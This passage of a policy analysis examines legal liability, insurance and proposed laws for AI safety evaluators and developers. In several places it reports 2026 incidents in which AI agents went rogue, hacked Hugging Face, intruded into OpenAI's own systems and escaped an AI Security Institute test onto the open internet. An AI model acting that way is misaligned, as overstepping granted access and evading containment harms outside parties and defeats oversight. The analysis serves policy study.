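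OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the break-in. But the complaint cites an OpenAI research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general also noted that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

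The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents. A company that publishes less about the dangers it finds, as a cautious lawyer might advise, could therefore strengthen a deception claim against itself.

### Harm after a favourable report

An evaluator can also face a claim long after a test that went smoothly. Suppose a firm tests a model in May and reports that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. In August the developer gives the model new tools. In October an agent built on the model shuts down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. Under section 324A, which lets people outside a contract sue over careless services, the family would have to show that the evaluator was careless and, for instance, that the developer had relied on the report instead of doing its own check.

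The evaluator's best defence is that it tested a different system. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that even an unchanged model can behave differently when its developer changes its instructions, filters or tools. A developer may also have riskier models than the one the evaluator saw. An evaluator that records exactly which model and settings it tested therefore gives readers better information and narrows its legal duty, as in the *Byers* case. A disclaimer can clarify the limits of the promise, but it doesn't bind the patient.

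A narrow, one-off test is legally the safest thing for an evaluator to sell, but it reveals the least about how a developer manages its risks. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend continuous assessments by evaluators who have an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious concerns to the developer's board or a similar body. They would find more problems, but a claimant could also point to more warnings that they missed. Like an inspector who cannot shut down a plant, they would have no power to stop a release.

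As with the reactor repair, large firms have the most to lose from this kind of work. Suppose an evaluation earns a profit of $50,000, there is a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and there is a 10% chance that a court would then hold the evaluator liable for all of it. A professional services group with $10 billion in assets would expect to lose $1 million, so it would refuse. A nonprofit with $5 million in assets would expect to lose $500, so it would accept. Small nonprofits and a public institute do much of the best-known work in the field, which fits this reasoning, but a shortage of people with the right skills and access would produce the same pattern.

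### Breaking a developer's or a host's rules

Users of a public model must accept the developer's terms of service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, says these terms often prohibit safety research and so threaten researchers with bans or even legal action. The conflict is hard to avoid, because testing whether a model will help with a crime requires asking it to. A ban is probably the more practical threat, since the developer can impose one without going to court.

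Testers also have to consider laws against hacking. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows private suits as well as prosecutions over unauthorised access to computers. Permission usually distinguishes a hired security tester from an intruder.

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Outside security testers already have such protection for some of their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a version for AI that would cover legal claims and account bans.

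The California report says a safe harbour would "indemnify" safety research, but a developer's promise not to sue or ban a researcher does not reimburse the researcher for anyone else's claims or bind other companies. AISI was a trusted testing partner that could switch off the developers' filters, yet GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.

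| Claim against the evaluator | Developer's safe harbour | Developer's indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider harmed during a test | No protection | Pays, up to any cap |
| Outsider harmed after a favourable report | No protection | Pays, if it covers later claims |
| Developer alleges a breach of its terms | Protects | Not designed for this |
| Host alleges unauthorised access | No protection | Pays only if it covers such claims |

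An evaluator with its own contract can ask for both kinds of protection. The terms of these contracts are rarely public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether one includes an indemnity or how high its cap is. More is known about OpenAI's terms for the METR investigation. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of the agents' activity and let the researchers study the logs only in its offices. It first invited them for two days and later invited them back twice.

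Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to agree in advance on legal protection, access, confidentiality and the evaluator's independence. They suggest contract templates to avoid starting from scratch. But competing templates can delay an agreement. Talks on Swedish nuclear contracts stalled when the operator and the supplier each brought its own "mandatory" template.

### Insurers are leaving AI out of their policies

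An evaluator could pass some of its risk to an insurer, but many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Most existing business policies predate the technology and probably still cover it. Insurers call this silent cover and have not charged for it.

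An accountancy firm that uses a chatbot to summarise documents might lose a small part of its insurance protection to an AI exclusion, but an AI evaluator could lose nearly all of it. Much depends on the wording. An exclusion for losses caused by the policyholder's own use of AI would probably apply to losses from agents that escape during a test, but perhaps not to those from a mistaken report on somebody else's model.

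Some insurers now offer explicit AI cover. CSIS reports that CFC, a specialist insurer, added it to seven product lines in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Such policies have limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. In the example of the altered code, a $50 million policy would pay at most half of the $100 million loss, if it covered testing at all.

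Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, names four start-ups that are competing to provide AI cover or help insurers price it: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. He works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the market's growth, though he finished the underlying research before joining. He says their main purpose is to reassure business customers who are wary of buying AI products. An evaluator needs a different kind of cover, for its own mistaken judgment about another company's product.

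Developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is limited to roughly $300 million and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An evaluator that relies on a developer's indemnity may therefore depend on what the developer itself can pay. Even without insurance, the largest AI companies could honour a much larger indemnity than the nuclear operator in the earlier examples, but a start-up probably could not.

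Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think that individual companies could buy billions of dollars of insurance cover by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Their paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is partly the industry's view of its own prospects, since Trout's employer and several insurers and brokers contributed authors, but researchers from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic also took part.

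The paper also describes a serious obstacle, which is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The actuaries surveyed about computer warranties charged the most for that kind of linked, uncertain loss.

Trout thinks insurers can make up for the lack of past claims because a live AI system, unlike a reactor, is cheap to test. AISI's test partly supports him, since 122 runs were enough to reveal the behaviour. But the test took place partly on the open internet and put real people at risk, so collecting the data can itself cause the kind of loss an insurer wants to price.

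Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require regular tests of their customers' AI systems and use existing audit reports to speed up their decisions. This would bring evaluators more work, but more parties would also rely on their reports. Those parties would include insurers, which may try to recover their money from an evaluator after paying a claim on a system it had approved.

### Has liability kept evaluators away?

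The clearest evidence of deterrence concerns developers' terms of service, which the California report describes as suppressing safety research. The open letter supports this, but many of its signatories would benefit from what it requested, and it can't show how many tests never took place.

Like the volunteers at abandoned mines, independent researchers have no fee to raise when their legal risk goes up. A researcher who fears a ban can instead study a model that anyone can download. That research is still useful, but it provides less information about the most advanced systems, which their developers usually keep on their own computers.

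It is harder to tell how much evaluators worry about lawsuits from outsiders. Charnock and colleagues warn that legal risk can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their findings, and they suggest writing a safe harbour into evaluation agreements. Their warning is plausible, but it is not based on a count of cases.

Trout writes that after a hack, cyber insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A developer's lawyers could similarly ask an AI evaluator to limit what it shares with the developer. The investigation would still take place, but the developer's engineers would learn less from it.

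There is little sign that legal risk drove evaluators away after the two incidents of July 2026. METR's researchers started work at OpenAI on 29 July. Within a week, the 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, but the company still invited the researchers back, and METR published its findings in late August. AISI halted related tests within an hour of the alert and then published a detailed account of its own mistakes. Both cases are weak tests, though, because METR was mostly reading records of what the agents had done, which is much safer than running them with internet access, and AISI is part of a government, which a lawsuit is unlikely to bankrupt.

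Developers also have legal reasons to keep evaluators out. One likely worry, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that an evaluator with wide access might uncover misconduct and create legal risk. Liability can therefore limit safety testing even if nobody would sue the evaluator. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host evaluators with this kind of access, but they did so before California sued.

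Other obstacles are easier to see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that legal protection matters alongside model access and institutional standing, and that AI auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places. Many rigorous tests also require more access than an ordinary user has.

In the METR investigation, access was the main limit. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, said the team did not learn about the agents' complex organisation until its last day at OpenAI. The team could not run the main model involved. It had little time to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so it used AI models similar to those under investigation, and these often accepted the agents' reasoning too readily.

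The investigation also excluded the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI had ruled it out. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought that intrusion was probably more important than the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood thanked OpenAI in their report and explained in a footnote that their work depends on good relationships with AI companies. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid offending a developer even if the evaluator faces no legal risk.

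## What proposed AI liability laws would do to safety work

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have proposed very different rules for who pays when an AI system does serious damage. Most of these rules target developers, and their effect on firms that test AI systems often depends on a definition or an exemption.

This section applies each proposed law to the same hypothetical case. An evaluator with $5 million in assets receives $500,000 to test a new model. It spends $450,000 on the work and reports no serious problem. Months later, agents running on the model attack companies that never dealt with the developer. The attacks cause $2 billion in losses, made up of $1.2 billion in ruined equipment and $800 million in sales lost by firms that depended on the attacked companies.

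### Ordinary negligence

Under present American law, the victims can sue both the developer and the evaluator, but they have to prove carelessness. The claims for lost sales would probably fail, because they are purely financial and section 324A, on careless services, covers only physical harm. The victims could still pursue the other $1.2 billion in claims.

Carelessness is hard to prove when the AI developer holds the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it difficult to establish who is liable, and proposes much fuller safety documentation. Until developers publish more, an evaluator's report may be one of the few documents victims can use as evidence, which gives them a reason to sue the evaluator too.

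Suppose the chance of the accident after the test is 0.5%, and that if it happens, there is a 10% chance that a court would make the evaluator pay for all the physical damage. The evaluator can lose only its $5 million, so its expected loss is $2,500 against a profit of $50,000, and it takes the job. A professional services group with $10 billion in assets would expect to lose $600,000 and would refuse.

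The calculation for the small evaluator excludes legal fees. If defending the case costs $3 million, the evaluator loses more than half its assets even if it wins. The developer can promise to reimburse it, and the two can limit what they owe each other, but no contract between them binds the victims.

### Strict liability for developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known case for strict liability in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Victims would then have to prove only that the model caused their losses. An Institute for Law & AI commentary supports this rule on the economic ground that companies do too much of an activity when other people bear part of its cost.

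Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts, so he would make the developer pay for that risk when a smaller accident, whose damages it can afford, reveals it.

Suppose releasing the model carried a 10% chance of the $2 billion accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $500 million. The developer will pay damages only in the 10% of cases where the smaller accident happens, so the punitive award has to be ten times the expected harm, or $5 billion. Adding $2 billion in compensation brings the total to $7 billion. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule first. Juries would also have to estimate the probability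 of something that has never happened.

Weil's rule is aimed at developers, so evaluators would still face only negligence claims. Evaluators would probably get more work. Suppose a test lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents $10 million of expected harm. A developer that is certain to pay for an accident would spend up to $10 million on the test. One that expects to pay only 10% of the time would spend up to $1 million.

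No American state has adopted Weil's proposal, but the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has drafted a similar model bill for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes caused by their most advanced models. Property damage of more than $1 billion within 12 months counts as a catastrophe, so the ruined equipment would meet the threshold. All the frontier developers that helped create the model would be jointly and severally liable, and could then recover shares from one another.

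Only frontier developers can be liable under the bill, which exempts universities and suppliers of evaluation tools, among others. Section 7 also voids any contract that requires someone else to indemnify a frontier developer for this liability. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, says that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model.

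The evaluator could still be sued. The bill preserves negligence claims against everyone, and it doesn't clearly stop a developer that has paid $2 billion from suing the evaluator for breach of contract over a careless test. An evaluator would want a cap on that claim, perhaps at its $500,000 fee.

A second model bill from the same group treats advanced AI models as products and would authorise joint and several liability among parties in a model's "value chain" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). If a court counted a paid evaluator as part of that chain, the evaluator could owe the whole $2 billion under this bill and nothing under the group's other one.

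### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

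None of this helps the companies in the example, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family could sue if the agents wrecked its home computer, but a factory could not sue for the same kind of damage.

The directive lists who is liable, starting with the manufacturer, the makers of defective components and the importer. Independent testers are not on the list, so a firm that only tests has little exposure. A security firm that supplies a safeguard built into the AI product, such as a filter, probably counts as a component maker and may be strictly liable if the safeguard fails. Contracts can't take away victims' rights, but the companies in the supply chain can divide the cost among themselves.

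The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped the companies more. It covered claims based on fault, including those brought by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The companies must therefore rely on each country's ordinary fault rules, most of which would also let them sue the evaluator if it was careless.

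### Three American bills aimed at developers

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The oldest of the three is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would create a federal claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Developers would also be strictly liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to others. The harm could be purely financial, so the lost sales would count.

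It is unclear whether the companies could sue. The bill's headings and findings mention harm to businesses, but section 301 gives the right to sue to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, who can seek damages "on behalf of individuals". A court might decide that a company harmed by an AI agent has no claim under the bill and must sue under state law.

The evaluator's position is also unclear. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and its definition of design includes "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning". The victims' lawyers could argue that a firm paid to test a model helps to design it. The argument is probably weak, since people don't normally say that a brake inspector designs cars, but the evaluator's insurer has to price the possibility. If the argument raised the chance of a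 court holding the large professional group liable from 10% to 30%, and the lost sales also counted, that group's expected loss would rise from $600,000 to $3 million. Adding a sentence to the bill that excludes independent evaluators would remove the problem.

Other parts of the bill could affect safety work without making evaluators liable. A developer's positive statement about its product can become a warranty, so a developer that advertises a clean test report may owe more if the report turns out to be wrong, and may prefer to keep the report private. A company using an AI system can become liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, but not if the change only reduces risk. The bill bars developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with the companies that use their systems, but doesn't restrict their contracts with evaluators.

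Some of the bill's language would take years of litigation to settle. Claimants wouldn't have to show that a safer design was available if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the bill doesn't define that term.

The second proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when the developers' agents cause harm. The companies in the example are such third parties. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, also describes developers as the act's target.

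The new claim therefore doesn't seem to cover evaluators, and developers would have more reason to hire them. Both effects depend on the wording of a formal bill. If the final version didn't change negligence claims, evaluators would be as exposed to them as they are now.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, deals with hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

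In the example, the evaluator isn't running the agents when they attack, so the operator rule doesn't apply to it. But the developer will argue that the evaluator's clean report gave it no reason to know about the danger. The victims will answer that the test was too narrow to show anything, and the evaluator will spend months as a witness.

The operator rule would matter more if agents escaped during a test, as they did from Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. A private evaluator that knowingly runs hacking agents with open internet access might fit the definition, if a court thought the arrangement reckless. Murphy says the heads of large AI companies would face prison. Damages often don't deter people at a firm with few assets, but criminal penalties for individuals do. These penalties could push evaluators to contain agents better, or persuade some to stop running realistic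 hacking tests.

### Protection in return for disclosure or certification

Some proposals reduce liability for developers that meet safety conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes ordinary liability as a stick and immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure as a carrot. In principle, a company can be fully open about its practices if it doesn't have to worry that its own documents will be used against it in court.

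The narrowest example is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 and Congress has not passed. It would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients, provided the developers disclose specified information about those models. NBC News reported that the protection would not extend to recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would not apply to the $2 billion accident, because the agents were not helping a professional serve a client.

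California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, went further. An early version would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury and property damage if a private body approved by the state had certified its model. California's two-year legislative session ended in August 2026, so the bill would have to start again if it had not passed by then. In Illinois, SB 3444 appears to make a developer's protection depend on two documents. The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires a published safety protocol that the developer has followed and a transparency report at the time of release. A developer can skip both if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

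MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds the same split across state legislatures. Some bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

Suppose the evaluator's report had given the developer complete protection from liability. The companies would still have $2 billion of losses, but they could no longer sue the richest defendant. The evaluator, whose name is on the report, would be the obvious one to sue, so shielding the developer would increase the evaluator's exposure unless the law protected it too. Careful evaluators might refuse to issue certificates or charge far more for them. Demand for reports would also rise because they would now be worth money to developers, so the number of evaluators might increase even as the most careful ones left.

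### Licensed verifiers who can't be sued

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects evaluators instead of developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would assess how well the developer manages catastrophic risk, report at least every six months and warn the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. In return, section 5(q) would make it immune from all claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed.

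The only exception is a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the claimant needs "clear and convincing evidence". Nobody died in the example, so the companies could not recover anything from the verifier even if it had deliberately hidden a flaw. The wording also seems to cover the developer's claims, including those under its contract with the verifier.

With the immunity, the large professional group would take the job instead of declining it, because its expected liability would fall from $600,000 to nothing, leaving a $50,000 profit. The small evaluator would save only $2,500 in expected damages. Protection from the cost of being sued is worth more to it, and the bill prevents claimants from demanding documents until the verifier has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

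Several kinds of evaluator get less protection. The Act requires annual audits for a wider group of developers but gives the auditors no immunity. A licensed verifier's immunity covers models it assesses under the Act, so it might not cover a separate $500,000 test that the developer commissions voluntarily. Subcontractors take on all the verifier's obligations, but the text does not clearly give them the verifier's immunity, a problem similar to the one welding firms and valve makers faced on the Russian reactors.

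The size of the accident also matters, because the Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Read literally, a verifier would be immune after the $2 billion accident but perhaps not after one that cost $300 million, though liability for either would bankrupt a firm with $5 million.

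Anthropic's draft bill, a leaked copy of which Politico published on 16 October 2026, resembles the FRONTIER Act but is weaker. According to CNA, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. CNA's report describes the evaluators' duties but no protection from lawsuits. Without such protection, the evaluator in the example would face the same negligence claims as today, and victims could also accuse it of neglecting its official duties.

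The draft got a hostile reception. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he praised its rules on evaluators' access to information and their continuing employment. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

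### Should an evaluator have to pay?

Supporters of wide liability argue that the attacked companies did nothing wrong and can't see inside the developer's laboratory. If everyone whose carelessness contributed can be made to pay, the victims don't have to work out who made the decisive mistake, and each firm has a reason to check its part of the work. An Institute for Law & AI blog post recommends joint and several liability for harms involving AI so that the cost falls on those responsible and most able to prevent them. It also suggests limiting powerful developers' use of indemnities to avoid responsibility.

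Evaluators may need the threat of a lawsuit more than most contractors because they depend on developers' goodwill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls developers' payments to evaluators a conflict of interest. An evaluator that can never lose a lawsuit has one less reason to resist pressure from developers.

The case for narrow liability is that the specialists are scarce and can choose other work. Suing the evaluator in the example would recover at most $5 million, or 0.25% of the loss, and could close a firm that might have found the next flaw. The developer built the model, decided to release it, can stop it and earns the profits.

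Liability would not make this evaluator much more careful, either. Suppose an extra $100,000 of tests would lower the chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.4%, reducing expected harm by $2 million. The tests would reduce the evaluator's own expected losses by only $500. They would save the large group $120,000, so it would run them, but it has already refused the job. The group might accept a $600,000 fee and run the tests if it could rely on courts to recognise careful work, but the standard of care is still unsettled.

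Evidence from other industries partly supports each side. Enough contractors kept bidding on Superfund work without an indemnity, but Western firms held back from work on Soviet-designed reactors. AI evaluation currently looks more like the reactor work, because few firms are qualified and little insurance is available.

But that is a reason to protect evaluators, not developers, and people often confuse the two. A federal policy proposal summarised by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and warns Congress against open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. Developers have large assets and control the product, so making them pay changes what they do. The best argument for sparing them is that nobody can prevent every misuse of a general-purpose tool. That argument is fair when a criminal gives the instructions, but weak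 when an agent attacks companies on its own.

My arithmetic tends to support making developers liable and giving evaluators limited protection, but it doesn't justify the FRONTIER Act's immunity for deliberate deception. An exception for fraud would put very little burden on an honest evaluator beyond the risk of having to answer false accusations.

### When a certificate becomes a shield

A developer may buy a test to make its model safer or to have evidence to use in court. Suppose it expects a 50% chance of losing in court after a $2 billion accident if it has no test report, and a 10% chance if it has one. A thorough test cuts the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%, while a worthless test leaves it at 1%.

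| Rule | Developer's saving from a worthless test | Developer's saving from a thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | $10 million |
| Negligence, with a report as evidence of care | $8 million | $9 million |
| Complete protection for certified models | $10 million | $10 million |

The thorough test prevents $10 million of expected harm under every liability rule, but under negligence it is worth only $1 million more to the developer than the worthless test. Under complete protection from liability it is worth no more than the worthless test, so a developer would choose the cheapest or most lenient certifier it could find.

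Defenders of certification reply that the FRONTIER Act gives the developer no immunity, so victims can still sue the developer, which has the money to pay them, after a clean report. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court may similarly consider a product's compliance with safety regulations, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect.

Verifiers can also lose their licences. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when the work "does not hold up in the field". If a licence would bring a firm $800,000 a year in profit for ten years, losing it would cost the firm $8 million, more than the $5 million it could lose in court. The bill excuses a verifier that identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rewards honest warnings but may also encourage verifiers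 to list every conceivable weakness.

The threat of revocation is weak if it depends on catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could work for years before one happened. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by letting officials order another assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, but whether that works depends on how often they do it. A government that repeated one assessment in ten would give verifiers far more reason to be careful than one that waited for an accident.

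### The rules compared

Everything in the last column is inferred, because no country has tried these rules on AI evaluators. In the third column, "inferred" marks an interpretation that the proposal's text doesn't settle.

| Regime and status | Main defendants | Evaluator's exposure after the $2 billion accident | Likely effect on willingness to contract (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, in force | Developer, evaluator and anyone else who was careless | Up to its $5 million, if the victims prove carelessness and reliance or another link | Small firms accept, rich firms hesitate |
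| Weil's strict liability, proposed in 2024 | Developer | Negligence claims only (inferred) | More demand for thorough tests, little change in supply |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, a model for states | Frontier developers | None under the bill, but negligence claims remain | More demand, and more confidence if contracts cap the developer's claims |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive, applies from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer, component makers, importer and some others | None under the directive, and the companies can't use it | Little change for testers, more caution among firms that supply safeguards |
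| AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 | Developer, sometimes deployer | Possibly strict liability, if testing counts as design (inferred) | Less willingness until lawmakers clarify the definition |
| CLAIM Act, a discussion draft from October 2026 | Developer | Probably no new exposure (inferred) | More demand for tests |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced in October 2026 | Developer and operator of the agents | None as operator in this case, but possible if agents escape during a test (inferred) | Fewer live hacking tests, or better containment |
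| RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 | Developer, since the shield doesn't cover this accident | Same as under negligence | Little change |
| Certification shield, as in an early version of SB 813 | Evaluator and others, if the developer is protected | Higher, unless the law also protects certifiers (inferred) | Careful firms may leave while lenient ones enter |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Developer | None for a licensed verifier's assessments, but auditors remain exposed | Large firms more willing to become verifiers |
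| Anthropic's draft, under revision since October 2026 | Developer and evaluator, under existing law (inferred) | Same as under negligence, unless the revised bill adds protection (inferred) | More demand, with hesitation among rich firms |

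## Could AI liability be channelled as nuclear liability is?

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers by barring victims' claims against them. Nuclear law also protects repair firms, but in return the plant operator must compensate victims without proof of fault and carry insurance. Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed a similar exchange for AI in 2024. He later joined the AI insurer AIUC.

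### Trout's proposal

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making the developers of the most advanced models solely liable to outsiders for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers would still have to settle the criteria. He suggests a minimum amount of damage, certain technical failures, certain threats (such as chemical or biological ones) and certain targets (such as critical infrastructure). A week-long regional blackout caused by an AI agent would probably qualify. An agent gaining control of the grid might also qualify, even if engineers shut it down before it did anything.

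The developer would be liable without fault. It would lose most of its defences, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout cites research finding that developers can usually prevent AI accidents at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent accidents as models act more independently and as developers know more about the models than anyone else.

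Channelling would make one party solely liable to victims. As in nuclear law, this would cut litigation and let insurers commit all their capacity to one policy.

Trout would cap the developer's liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so he would set the cap well above that amount and require insurance. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would lead developers to do less work on AI without making them more careful, and that AI's benefits justify keeping premiums affordable.

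Insurance would be compulsory because a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. Trout also suspects that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger, much as the most optimistic bidder tends to win a repair contract. A premium replaces a distant, uncertain loss with a bill due now. Requiring every developer to buy cover also prevents careful developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with only the careless ones.

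### Who pays above the insurance limit

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than $20 billion of property and casualty cover. If the law capped a developer's liability at $200 billion, at least $180 billion would be uninsured. Someone else would have to guarantee that amount, or victims would depend on the developer's remaining assets.

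CSIS suggests copying the layers of the Price-Anderson Act. Private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay the next layer, in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay above that. These amounts are similar to the nuclear ones, but CSIS considers the order of the layers more important. It wants Congress to prepare the federal backstop now but start it only once there is enough incident data to set its size.

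An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If five developers had to fund a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times what American owners can owe per reactor. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each. A flaw common to several developers' models could also cause several accidents at once, when the pool's members could least afford to help one another.

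An article in Lawfare proposes a pool with no fixed amount. Frontier AI companies would be jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Such monitoring has had some success in the nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the board and the regulator. Rival AI companies might find it harder to inspect each other than neighbouring electric utilities do, because they have more trade secrets that an inspector could learn.

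Investors could supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds that would pay a high yield but lose their value after a defined AI disaster. Trout and colleagues expect such bonds to be expensive because investors must put up the whole sum in advance. Similar bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government cover for losses too large for any private scheme. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. If the estimate were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $500 million. Weil's punitive damages would charge for the same risk by adding $5 billion to the bill after a smaller accident that had a 10% chance of happening. Both cost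 the developer $500 million on average, but the fee doesn't depend on a jury's estimate or on whether the developer still has $5 billion when the accident happens.

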